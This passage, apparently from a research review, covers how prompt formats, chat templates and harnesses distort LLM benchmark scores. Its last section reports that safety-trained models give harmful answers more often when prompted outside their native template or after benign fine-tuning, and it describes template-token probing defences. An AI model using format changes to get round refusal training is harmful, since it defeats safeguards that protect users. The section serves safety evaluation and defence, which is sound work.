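Another way to run fewer evaluations is to use results from other models. *N$^2$* (2025) applies nearest-neighbour methods to the PromptEval data. If a model hasn't been run on one subject, the method estimates its distribution of scores from models and subjects with similar results elsewhere. This suits a leaderboard with many entries, but it is riskier for a new training method, because a model trained that way may respond to format differently from any model already in the data.

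### A budget for comparing two methods

In the earlier example, two methods had a true gap of 2 points, and a random format reversed their order 32% of the time because the difference varied across formats with a standard deviation of 4.24 points. Averaging the difference over F formats divides its standard deviation by √F, so

chance of the wrong order = Φ(−2√F / 4.24)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Ten formats bring the chance down to about 7%, and 13 bring it below 5%. The number needed grows with the square of the variation and shrinks with the square of the gap. A gap of 1 point would take 49 formats, while a gap of 5 points would take two.

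The calculation assumes that the evaluator draws formats independently from the population of interest, that the difference is roughly normal across that population, and that nothing else adds noise. The "true gap" is the average difference over that population. The evaluator would need more formats to demonstrate the order than to get it right, about 36 for an 80% chance that a 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

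The standard deviation of 4.24 assumes an interaction of 3 points per method, but real values vary. In the comparison of decoding methods by Zhang and colleagues, the differences varied by only about 1 point across templates, so a single template would correctly order two methods 2 points apart about 98% of the time. The interaction was larger in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), which studied 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a command line. In that test, the harness also supplies the tools and controls the agent's loop. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which would raise the requirement from 13 to 17. The leaderboard's published error margins separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but the margins overlapped for every pair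 once Messing included the variation between harnesses.

### Why more questions don't help

An evaluator short of formats may hope to make up for it with a longer test. That reduces the error from the choice of questions, but each new question carries the same format effect as the last. Suppose that, on a single question, the difference between the two methods has a standard deviation of 50 points, about what one would see if they disagreed on a quarter of the questions. With F formats and Q different questions in each, the variance of the measured gap is

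4.24²/F + 50²/(F × Q)

Only the second term contains Q.

| Formats | Questions in each | Answers per method | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

A thousand answers spread over ten formats give a better estimate of a model's performance across formats than ten thousand answers in one format. In practice, most of the work is writing the formats and checking that the extractor can parse the replies to each.

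Longer tests also make the problem harder to see, because the usual error margins keep shrinking. Messing showed this by having language models judge pairs of model replies that people had voted on in Chatbot Arena. A 95% interval based on one judge and one prompt should contain the average over all the judges and prompts 95% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons it did so only 78% of the time, and with 100 it did so more often. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports the same limit for judges. On three of four benchmarks, two judges with 30 questions gave more reliable scores than one judge could with any number of questions.

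When a test is short, adding questions still matters more than adding prompts. In Messing's analysis of 200 MMLU questions, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the score, and the prompt for 2.7%. The best plan was to use all the available questions first, then use the remaining budget on new prompts. At large budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with using a single prompt.

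Both methods should be tested in the same formats, so that any effect a format has on both cancels when their scores are compared. Suppose this shared effect has a standard deviation of 5 points. If each method gets its own random formats, the variance of the difference for each pair of formats rises from 18 to 18 + 25 + 25 = 68. With ten formats per method, the chance of ranking the methods in the wrong order is then 22% instead of 7%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 46 formats per method. Using the same questions for both methods helps for the same reason.

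### Which formats belong in the sample?

All these estimates describe the population of formats sampled, so the choice of population can determine the result. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made several kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the points each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks. Padding means extra characters around the prompt, such as spaces or quotation marks, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

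| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Machine paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B would look the most robust of the four models in a sample of paraphrases and the least robust in a sample of padded prompts. Romanou and colleagues also found that a single kind of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. They ran each test once, so some of those ranking changes may be due to chance.

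Machine paraphrasing is the easiest way to vary a prompt, and most paraphrases keep the meaning. When Mizrahi and colleagues checked theirs by hand, 90% were correct for the simple language tasks and 84% for the harder reasoning tasks, and removing the faulty ones barely affected the rankings. Faulty paraphrases distort a worst score more, because a single paraphrase can determine it. Automatic checks of meaning are imperfect. The paraphrased judge instructions in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had an average embedding similarity of 0.93, but human annotators rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100.

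A subtler bias comes from the style of the paraphrasing model. Romanou and colleagues suggest that its tidy, standard language may make questions easier. If so, paraphrases understate the difficulty caused by real wording, since people who type in a hurry misspell words and leave things out. Claims about how well a chatbot serves its users are better tested on a sample of prompts that people actually wrote, with common phrasings counted more often than rare ones. Lior and colleagues instead treat every format as equally likely, which is convenient but doesn't match any particular group of users.

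Typos matter much less for comparing training methods, since harnesses don't introduce them. The relevant prompts are those that competent evaluators use, including prompts with the chat template on or off and with different numbers of worked examples. An unrealistic set, such as one with the symbol labels that Alzahrani and colleagues tried, would exaggerate sensitivity. In a more ordinary case, one of Messing's five MMLU prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the output limit cut off many replies. Messing excluded that prompt. Counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to the choice of prompt from 2.7% to 70%.

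A narrow set of prompts, by contrast, can leave out larger sources of variation. Messing's four remaining prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, but they all had to keep the same answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Evaluators vary all three, which can change scores much more than wording does. Messing treats them as separate design choices because they may change what the test measures. Evaluators can do the same by averaging over wordings within each setup and reporting the setups separately, since an overall mean would depend on how many formats of each kind were in the pool.

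A test can also understate a model's sensitivity to formatting if it uses formats from the training data. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes how NVIDIA built a pool of varied prompts from 50 hand-written combinations of instruction and answer format, each with a matching search pattern for extracting the answer. Scores for early versions of its Nemotron models had varied by up to 15 points between phrasings of the same questions. Training on a mixture with 75% varied prompts roughly halved the variation. The matching search patterns also make such a pool attractive for evaluation, but a model trained on it has already seen those formats, so its robustness to other prompts can only be measured with formats from outside the pool.

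## What should labs and papers standardise?

Anyone who reports a gain from training has to choose a prompt for the base model and one for the trained model. Averaging over many formats still requires choosing a pool of formats, and a pool written for chat models will contain few prompts that suit a base model. Evaluators can defend at least four policies for choosing prompts, and these can give very different gains for the same two models.

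### Four policies, one comparison

With a *common format*, every model gets the same prompts, so anyone can repeat the test and no developer can tune the prompt to favour one model. This works best when the models are of the same kind, such as all base models. It fails when only some of the models were trained on the format.

A *native format* policy tests each model with the template and wording it was post-trained on. This suits a customer choosing between finished chat models, since products will send the models text in that form. But a base model has no native format, so the evaluator has to invent one, and that decision can double the reported gain from post-training.

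A *best format* policy searches for the prompt in which each model scores highest. This is the strictest test of a training method, because it excludes any gain that a better prompt could have achieved. However, the comparison is biased if one model gets a larger search. Suppose a model's scores vary across formats with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a team tries 20 prompts on its own model but only one on the baseline. The best of 20 is on average 5.6 points above the mean, so the team would, on average, report a gain of that size even if the training had no effect.

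*Equal practice* means training every model on the benchmark's task before scoring it. This removes most of the advantage of having seen similar questions before, so the scores are more useful to someone choosing a model to fine-tune. However, they no longer describe the models as released, and the training may erase the improvement the evaluator set out to measure.

The table shows MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its developer's instruct version under the first three policies. Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured all the scores except the one with four worked examples, which Liu and colleagues measured. The two groups got the same score for the base model with the chat template, so their setups seem close enough to compare.

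| Policy | Base model's prompt | Base | Instruct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common format, chat template | Chat template | 50.6% | 82.2% | +31.6 |
| Common format, no template | Bare question | 72.2% | 83.6% | +11.4 |
| Native format, by custom | Four worked examples | 61.6% | 82.2% | +20.6 |
| Native format, by Liu's hypothesis | Bare question | 72.2% | 82.2% | +10.0 |
| Best format, with or without template | Bare question | 72.2% | 83.6% | +11.4 |

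The common format policy can give either the largest gain in the table or one of the smallest. The closest evidence on equal practice comes from Wang and Heckel, who tested other fine-tuned versions of this base model and found that their lead over it nearly disappeared.

The best-format policy is the most convincing of the four for a claim about what training achieved, but it needs the most discipline. A score in a common format is still useful alongside it because other teams can compare their own results with that score.

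### A common format for base models

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), the best-documented common format, was a response to scores that could not be compared. The paper collects published results on ARC-Challenge. Hugging Face's leaderboard had Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B almost level, at 59.4% and 60.2%, while Meta reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources used 25 worked examples, but the leaderboard compared the probabilities of the full answers without listing the options, whereas Meta listed the options with letters.

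OLMES (Open Language Model Evaluation Standard) sets every detail of the prompt for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. On most of them, the prompt begins with "Question:" and ends with "Answer:". A space before each option's letter makes it the same token as the letter in the answer. All models get the same five worked examples, which the team picked by hand to keep the answer letters balanced.

OLMES uses a random sample of 1,000 questions for five of the ten benchmarks, because variation from the prompt would usually outweigh the precision gained from more questions. It also specifies how to adjust for length when comparing the probabilities of full answers.

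OLMES leaves one choice open, whether to letter the answer options. The evaluator runs each model both ways and keeps the higher score. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of 15 base models scored near chance with letters but better than chance without them, while Llama-3-70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% without. Using only one format would therefore have hidden differences among either the weak models or the strong ones. Keeping the higher score is a small search for the best format, with two attempts per model, but luck adds little to the result. For a model whose true accuracy is 70% in both formats, taking the higher of two scores on 1,000 questions adds less than a point on average.

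Small departures from the rules also had little effect on scores. Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation, three of the five worked examples, or both, for five models on three benchmarks. The average over the four versions was never more than 1.4 points from the original score. They warn that more unusual prompts would cause larger differences.

Some models will do badly in whatever shared format is chosen. OLMES deliberately makes no allowance for models that can handle only one kind of answer label, because Gu and colleagues want to encourage models that give reasonable outputs for any reasonable input. This is sensible for ranking base models but works poorly for measuring the gain from post-training, since a baseline score lowered by the format makes the training look more effective.

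### Separate rules for chat models

OLMES covers only base models and multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues left for later how to extract answers from generated text and how to divide a prompt into chat messages. Their employer, the Allen Institute for AI, addressed both problems in the evaluation suite for its Tülu 3 models. *Tulu 3* (2024) specifies the settings for each task, and the table shows some of them.

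| Benchmark | Worked examples | Chat template | Where the examples go | How the harness reads the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | On | Separate turns | The last number in the reply |
| MATH | 4 | On | Separate turns | Any of three patterns |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 3 | Off | One block of text | Word overlap with the reference |
| MMLU-Pro and GPQA | 0 | On | None | The requested phrase, then looser patterns |

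The extractor uses three patterns for MATH because models often ignored the answer format in the worked examples. Using three patterns instead of one raised some scores by up to 10 points. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the extractor looks for the exact phrase that the prompt asks for. If that fails, it tries similar phrases, then the last letter in parentheses, then the last capital letter standing alone.

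The Tülu 3 team also kept a set of benchmarks unseen until the models were finished, and wrote their prompts to resemble what a user might type. These prompts have clear instructions, ask for concise reasoning, and don't present worked examples as a fake conversation. To check this approach, the team took a set of mathematics questions from DeepMind and compared such a prompt with one adapted from base model tests. The new prompt raised the scores of eight models and lowered those of four. Three of the twelve come from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B:

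| Post-training of Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt adapted from base model tests | Prompt written for chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruct version | 20.0% | 39.4% |
| SFT on Tülu 2 data | 21.7% | 13.6% |
| SFT and preference training on Tülu 2 data | 18.6% | 14.5% |

SFT on Tülu 2 data scores slightly higher than Meta's post-training with the first prompt, but 26 points lower with the second. The two Tülu 2 models also swap order, though by a small margin. This is an unusually direct example of the prompt determining which post-training recipe scores higher. A common format can't prevent it, because each column already uses one format for every model. The reversals were much smaller on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, where Gemma 2 9B and a version with further preference training swapped places between two prompts by a point or less.

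A carefully designed extractor can still miss answers from the developer's own models. The Tülu 3 models had learned to write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language, because MATH problems call for it. They also used LaTeX on the DeepMind questions, which don't need it, and the extractor often failed.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of models from the same institute, uses separate tests for base models and chat models. The base suite has 43 tasks, including multiple-choice versions of five tests that normally require a written answer. On Natural Questions, a trivia test, the 7B base model scored 32.6% when it wrote the answer and 69.4% when it chose from a list. For very small models, the suite measures how well the model predicts the reference answer, because accuracy would be close to chance.

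For the chat models, Olmo 3's rules require generated answers, a temperature of 0.6, repeated sampling on small tests and a shared set of extraction patterns. The base and chat suites each suit their own kind of model, but a reader can't calculate a gain by subtracting a base-suite score from a chat-suite score, even when both tables use the same benchmark name.

The base suite also contains some scores that look like format failures. Granite 3.3 8B scored 48.5% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, but 0.0% on HumanEval, a similar set on which most of the other models scored above 30%. Nemotron Nano 9B scored 82.3% on GSM8K and 4.5% on MATH. Gaps this large probably come from a mismatch between the prompt, the model's output and the scorer rather than from differences in ability. If a developer used Granite's 0.0% as the baseline for post-training, most of the reported gain would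 come from fixing that mismatch.

### The leaderboard dispute

In 2024, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard began testing chat models with their own templates. Etherll soon complained in *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation*, a post on the leaderboard's discussion page, that a Qwen2.5-7B variant scored much lower when re-evaluated with the template on, and asked the staff to undo the second evaluation. A staff member replied that the model's files contained a chat template, so the leaderboard was right to use it.

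People who chat with the model will normally use the template, so the lower score may describe their experience better. But the leaderboard displayed only the latest evaluation, whichever format it used, so the same model appeared to have become worse. The staff member acknowledged this problem and planned to label the two kinds of evaluation separately.

A template in a model's files also doesn't prove that the model was trained with it. The name of Etherll's model suggests that it was made with DELLA, a method for merging fine-tuned models, and a merged model may inherit a template that only some of its sources used. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model but comes with a chat template, which lowers its MATH-500 score by 22 points. A native format policy therefore requires developers to state which template they used in training.

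Where this is unclear, an evaluator can run the test with and without a chat template and report both results. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a study of everyday knowledge in several languages, did this for 30 models. The runs without a template took about three and a half hours, mostly on a single GPU, and the runs with one took about as long. For a short test, running both versions takes little extra time and avoids the leaderboard's problem.

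### Searching for the best format

When evaluators search for the best prompt for a base model and a post-trained model, they should include several candidates that suit each and test both models on all of them. If all the candidates are variants of a chat template, the base model gets only bad prompts, so the search is unequal even if both models get the same number. Evaluators should choose each model's prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another, with the same answer checker and output limit throughout.

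Labs should set the output limit before they search for a prompt format. Westerhoff and colleagues limited replies to 50 tokens and rejected the chat template because scores were lower with it, although another team's earlier code had used the template for three of the four models that the two studies share. The token limit may have caused much of the drop, so with a longer limit Westerhoff and colleagues might have kept the template for some models.

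Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, warns that adapting the harness to each model can turn into optimising for the test and makes models harder to compare. This matters more for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools. The software that runs an agent, called a scaffold, supplies its prompts and tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and the leading products to find out what the best models can do.

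The objection is strongest when one organisation ranks many models, because it can't search for a good prompt format equally well for each one. It is weaker when a paper compares one base model with one trained version, because the search is small and leaving it out usually favours the author's own method.

### Equal practice and train-before-test

Base models can now differ in how familiar they are with test questions before post-training begins, because their training includes different amounts of instruction data. For example, instruction data made up about 6% of a late stage of Olmo 3's base training, including data written for Tülu 3's SFT.

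In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried to equalise this preparation. They took 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, both base and instruction-tuned, and 24 benchmarks that come with training questions. They trained each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, making five passes at each of three learning rates. They then used a separate set of questions to choose the best version of the model, and tested that version on the benchmark.

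The study measured how consistently different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, using Kendall's tau averaged over all 276 pairs of benchmarks.

| How the models took the test | Average Kendall's tau | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| As released, no examples | 0.52 | 76% |
| As released, five examples | 0.61 | about 80% |
| After practice | 0.76 | 88% |

The last column converts tau into a share of pairs, ignoring ties. Practice increased agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Five worked examples produced more than a third of the improvement without any training, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the task causes a good part of the disagreement.

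However, much of the agreement comes from large models beating small ones. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tau rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still disagreed about more than a third of model pairs. People nearly always compare training methods at one model size, where the benefit of practice is modest. The choice of benchmarks may also make the method look slightly better than it is, because Zhang and colleagues left out five on which more than a fifth of the models hadn't improved with training. Of the 24 benchmarks, 22 compare the probabilities of set answers, so the study provides little evidence about extraction.

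This policy still required a choice of template. For the instruction-tuned models, Zhang and colleagues tried training and testing both with and without a chat template and kept whichever did better on the separate questions, so equal practice included a small search for the best format.

The method takes a lot of compute. It produced 1,464 final models, one for each combination of model and benchmark, and required at least three times as many training runs. Zhang and colleagues reply that a tester would need fewer benchmarks, because the ranking on one would carry over to others. But many newer benchmarks have no training questions, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Base models can be ranked with less compute by how well they predict ordinary recent text. This ranking, made before any practice, was similar to the benchmark rankings after practice (a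 tau of 0.78). The match was weaker for instruction-tuned models (0.51), so this approach can't measure a post-training gain.

Practice can also remove most of the difference that post-training made. On Natural Questions, the Gemma-2-9B base model ranked first as released and its instruct version ranked 17th. After practice, they ranked first and second. Qwen2.5-14B and its instruct version moved from second and 24th to third and fourth. (Zhang and colleagues aligned these ranks with those on ARC-Challenge wherever the differences weren't statistically significant.) These results show that the instruct models still had most of their base models' potential on this task. But anyone who downloads one of these instruct models gets the version that ranked 17th or 24th, so Zhang and colleagues present train-before-test as an addition to ordinary testing, for when someone plans to adapt a model.

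### What evaluators disclose now

Public evaluation code differs even for a simple test. Epoch AI compared four harnesses for GPQA Diamond and found a different prompt in each. Of the two from OpenAI, the general evaluation code prompts the model to reason step by step and put the answer on a last line beginning with "Answer:", and samples at a temperature of 0.5 by default. The code for OpenAI's open gpt-oss models prompts for only the final letter and samples at 1.0.

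Differences in prompt and temperature may not matter much for reasoning models on a test like GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on it with several prompts and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points, and the range could be due to chance. Developers' published GPQA Diamond scores also matched independent runs.

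Epoch AI found that the company hosting an open model was the largest source of variation in results. Some hosts cut replies short, and one never received the reasoning effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Developers have themselves disclosed some effects of this kind, which readers could not have inferred from the scores. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. OpenAI disclosed that it had run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems.

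Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tried and failed to reconcile two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what was nominally the same model. Their audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scores each paper on whether it discloses five things: the exact benchmark, the harness, the sampling settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. Each item gets 1 if the paper or its code discloses it fully, 0.5 if partly, and 0 if not at all.

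| | Eight agent benchmarks | Four static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| *Mean score* | *0.38* | *0.66* |

Cost and benchmark identity account for most of the gap between the agent papers and those on static tests such as MMLU. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness item lowers the agent papers' mean, since it doesn't apply to static tests, but the mean would be slightly lower without it, at 0.36.

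One auditor scored every paper in a single pass, and some scores look inconsistent. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both describe their sampling method and report a single attempt per task, and both omit the software that ran the open models, yet one gets 0.5 for sampling settings and the other gets 1. The audit also covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about how well labs report their results today. It does show that the original papers gave later evaluators incomplete instructions.

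In a larger audit, *Rollout Cards* (2026) examined the code of 50 popular repositories for running and testing agents, and found that none reported the failure rate of runs alongside the score. The most common practice was to drop failed runs without counting them. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and crashes on 20 others. Its score is 60% if the crashes count as failures and 75% if the harness drops them. If a base model crashes more often than its trained version, dropping crashes would raise the base model's score more and shrink the reported gain from training.

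### A short reporting list

Six items would let a reader catch most of the errors that format can introduce into a reported gain.

| What to publish, for the base and the trained model | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| One complete prompt per task, exactly as the model received it, with special tokens visible | Readers can't see a missing assistant marker, a doubled start token or misplaced worked examples |
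| The chat template file and the harness version | A software update changes the prompt, and the change looks like progress |
| The system prompt, including any default the template inserts, or a statement that there was none | Two teams test the same model under different instructions |
| The extractor, and the share of replies in which it found an answer | Unread answers count as wrong answers |
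| The prompts tried on each model, and the questions used to choose between them | A gain from searching passes for a gain from training |
| All outputs, including cut-off and failed ones | Nobody can score the replies again with a better extractor |

The extraction rate is probably the easiest item to add, and it bounds the gain from training. If a model scores s and the extractor finds an answer in a share r of its replies, the true score lies between s and s + (1 − r), provided that the extractor credits no wrong answers. For example, a base model that scores 45% with an extraction rate of 70% has a true score between 45% and 75%. If the trained model scores 70% with a rate of 98%, its true score is between 70% and 72%. Training could then have raised accuracy by as much as 27 points or lowered it by as much as 5. If the extractor had also found an answer in 98% of the base model's replies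 and the base score were still 45%, the gain would be between 23 and 27 points.

Evaluators should report the share of replies cut off at the output limit as well as the share the answer extractor couldn't read, because some unread replies may have been cut off before reaching an answer. The extractor must also match the answer format used in training. The prompt for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics asks for the answer on its own line after "Answer:", so an extractor that reads only boxed answers could miss correct ones from those models.

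An evaluation harness could record most of the list automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide a template for a small file that the harness can write after every run, with the software versions, sampling settings, number of attempts and date. The file stores the system prompt as a hash, a short code that changes whenever the text does. The hash can show that two prompts differ, but not how, so the text itself is better where the evaluator can release it. The file would also need fields for the chat template and the extraction rate, which the published version lacks.

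### What papers owe and what labs owe

An academic paper on a training method usually starts from an open base model, so its authors can publish everything on the list. Most importantly, they should run the baseline themselves, as carefully as their own model, instead of copying a score from another paper. *Ambient LLMs* (2026), a paper on choosing data for SFT, documents its evaluation well in about a page of an appendix. It gives the exact versions of the harness and the main software libraries, describes the chat template, and confirms that the same template formatted the training data. A table lists the number of worked examples for each test, whether the prompt used the template or plain text, and how many tokens the model could write.

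Researchers testing a commercial model can't see the template the company's servers apply, so they can publish only the messages they sent. They should also report the host, if several offer the model, and the date of the test, because companies sometimes serve a new model under an old name.

Outsiders can't recover which templates, system prompts and answer formats a lab used in training, so the lab should publish the ones it recommends, along with its sampling settings. If it doesn't release the base model, nobody else can check the baseline, so it should either report the base model's score under a prompt chosen through a thorough search or make no claim about how much its post-training added. When it tests its model with a custom scaffold, it should also report a score with a public one.

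Labs also see their benchmark scores throughout development and can end up fitting the model to the tests. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) recommends that developers keep some tests unseen until the end and declare which ones. The Tülu 3 team did this with a new version of IFEval with different constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The final 8B model scored 82.4% on the original and 24.3% on the new version. The other models the team tested also showed large drops. The team suspects that models in general have overfitted to the original constraints, though the new ones may just be harder.

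Publishing every output is harder for a lab than for a university group. Some tests stay useful only while their questions are secret, and replies to questions about weapons may be dangerous to release. A reasonable compromise is to publish all outputs for public benchmarks and let an outside evaluator inspect the rest. For open models, the published outputs would also let anyone who runs the model through a hosting company compare replies and find out whether a low score comes from the model or the host.

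## Does safety-trained behaviour hold when the format changes?

Labs train models to refuse some requests and to express some attitudes rather than others. They usually train and test in a single chat template, so a good safety score may not carry over to other formats. How much this matters depends on the kind of test. Refusal tests count harmful answers to harmful requests, and running them only in the template used in training can make a model look safer than it is. Value tests record the opinions or attitudes a model expresses. Dangerous-capability tests measure how well a model could do something harmful if someone got it to try, and any format that suits the model badly makes it look less able, and so less dangerous.

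### Refusal outside the native template

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Kaifeng Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024; not the Lyu who studied answer extraction) tested Llama-2-7B-chat in its chat template and in plain text, before any further training. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on a wider range of models. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, as judged by a language model. Lyu and colleagues used DirectHarm4, their own set of 400 requests, Guo and colleagues used 700 requests from BeaverTails, and Budathoki and colleagues used HarmBench.

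| Unmodified chat model | Test | Native template | Without the chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | DirectHarm4 | 2.8% | 11.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | BeaverTails | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTails | 9.3% | 29.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | BeaverTails | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 33.9% |

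All seven comparisons show an effect in the same direction. Rates can be compared within a row, where the requests and judge stay the same, but not between tests, where they differ. An easier test can fail to show the effect. On AdvBench, a set of 520 blunt requests, Llama-2-7B gave one harmful answer in each format.

Most of the safe behaviour remains when the format changes. Even in plain text, the models gave no harmful answer to roughly two thirds of the requests or more. But two formats are a small sample. Gemma-2-9B looked like the most robust of the three models when Guo and colleagues compared only the native and minimal templates, but in a custom template its rate of harmful answers rose to 49.9%, while Llama-2-7B's fell to 0.9%.

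### Does refusal depend on the template's own tokens?

In a chat prompt, the same tokens always separate the request from the reply. A model processes text from left to right, so these are the only tokens before the reply that can carry information about the whole request. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that models learn to decide at these tokens whether to refuse.

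The tests covered six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The first test measured attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each earlier token influences the current one. It compared harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length. On the harmful ones, attention shifted from the request towards the template's tokens.

They then tested for cause and effect with activation patching. The model processes a harmful request, but at chosen positions the researchers replace its internal values with those from a harmless request. The effect of a position is

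effect = P(comply | harmful request, values replaced) − P(comply | harmful request)

Replacing the values at the template's tokens raised the probability of complying more than replacing them at the request's own tokens did.

This fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that refusal depends on those particular tokens. Any decision about how a reply starts has to pass through the last positions before it, so other decisions, such as which language to reply in, should also be somewhat concentrated there. The behaviour in plain text also suggests that other tokens can serve much of the same function.

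Leong and colleagues used the finding to build a defence. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal values, to recognise harmfulness at the template's positions. The same probes also worked while the model was writing its reply. When a probe detects harmful content, the defence adjusts the internal values to counteract it, so the decision no longer depends on a few tokens before the first word. With this defence, attacks on the models succeeded significantly less often.

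### Harmful behaviour that follows the training format

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data is harmless. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in several formats and tested each resulting model in every format. One format puts the Alpaca headings inside the chat template. Another adds a safety prompt, a system prompt asking for helpful but safe answers. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers on DirectHarm4, averaged over three training runs.

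| Format in fine-tuning | Tested with chat template | Tested with Alpaca headings | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Chat template | 11.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Alpaca headings | 8.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Safety prompt | 6.8% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

In every column, the version trained in that column's format gave the most harmful answers. Using the safety prompt in both training and testing raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to 18.1%, while using it only in testing kept the rate near 1%. Training on thousands of arithmetic questions under the safety prompt probably taught the model to answer whatever came after it.

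Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one in deployment. Arithmetic accuracy is then slightly lower, at 30.0% instead of 33.5%, but the original model scored only 6.5% with the safety prompt. The same approach reduced the rate of harmful answers from 27.0% to 4.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 21.5% to 2.5% for a Llama model fine-tuned on OpenOrca, a collection of general instructions. Fine-tuning on medical conversations had done little damage, so the approach made less difference there (3.8% against 1.5%).

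Budathoki and colleagues found a related pattern in distillation, in which a small model learns from reference answers and a larger model's token probabilities. They trained three small chat models on harmless instructions, either in the chat template or in plain text. The next table gives the change, in points, in harmful answers on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. Each figure compares the trained model with the original model in the same test format.

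| Model | Format in training | Change in chat template | Change in plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chat template | +4.1 | +19.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Plain text | +0.6 | +15.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Chat template | +35.3 | +51.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Plain text | +3.1 | +21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Chat template | +4.7 | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Plain text | −1.4 | +12.7 |

Budathoki and colleagues suggest training in plain text and deploying in the chat template, though they caution that nobody has tested this beyond their own setting. The advice appears to have almost no downside when models are tested only with the chat template, but in plain text the same models gave harmful answers 13 to 21 percentage points more often than the originals. The advice therefore suits a company whose servers always apply the template. It offers less protection for models that anyone can download, because whoever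 runs them chooses the format.

The loss of refusal extends beyond the training format. Models trained in the chat template lost more refusal in plain text than in the template. On HarmBench, the Llama model trained in plain text showed a different pattern: its rate rose by 17.6 points in the chat template and fell by 2.1 points in plain text.

Budathoki and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models. For each layer, they subtracted the average internal state on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Earlier research had linked the resulting "refusal direction" to whether a model refuses. They compared the directions before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction is unchanged. The similarity was at least 0.97 after training in plain text and between 0.53 and 0.75 after training in the chat template. However, they measured the directions only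 in the chat template, so an intact direction there is compatible with the losses in plain text.

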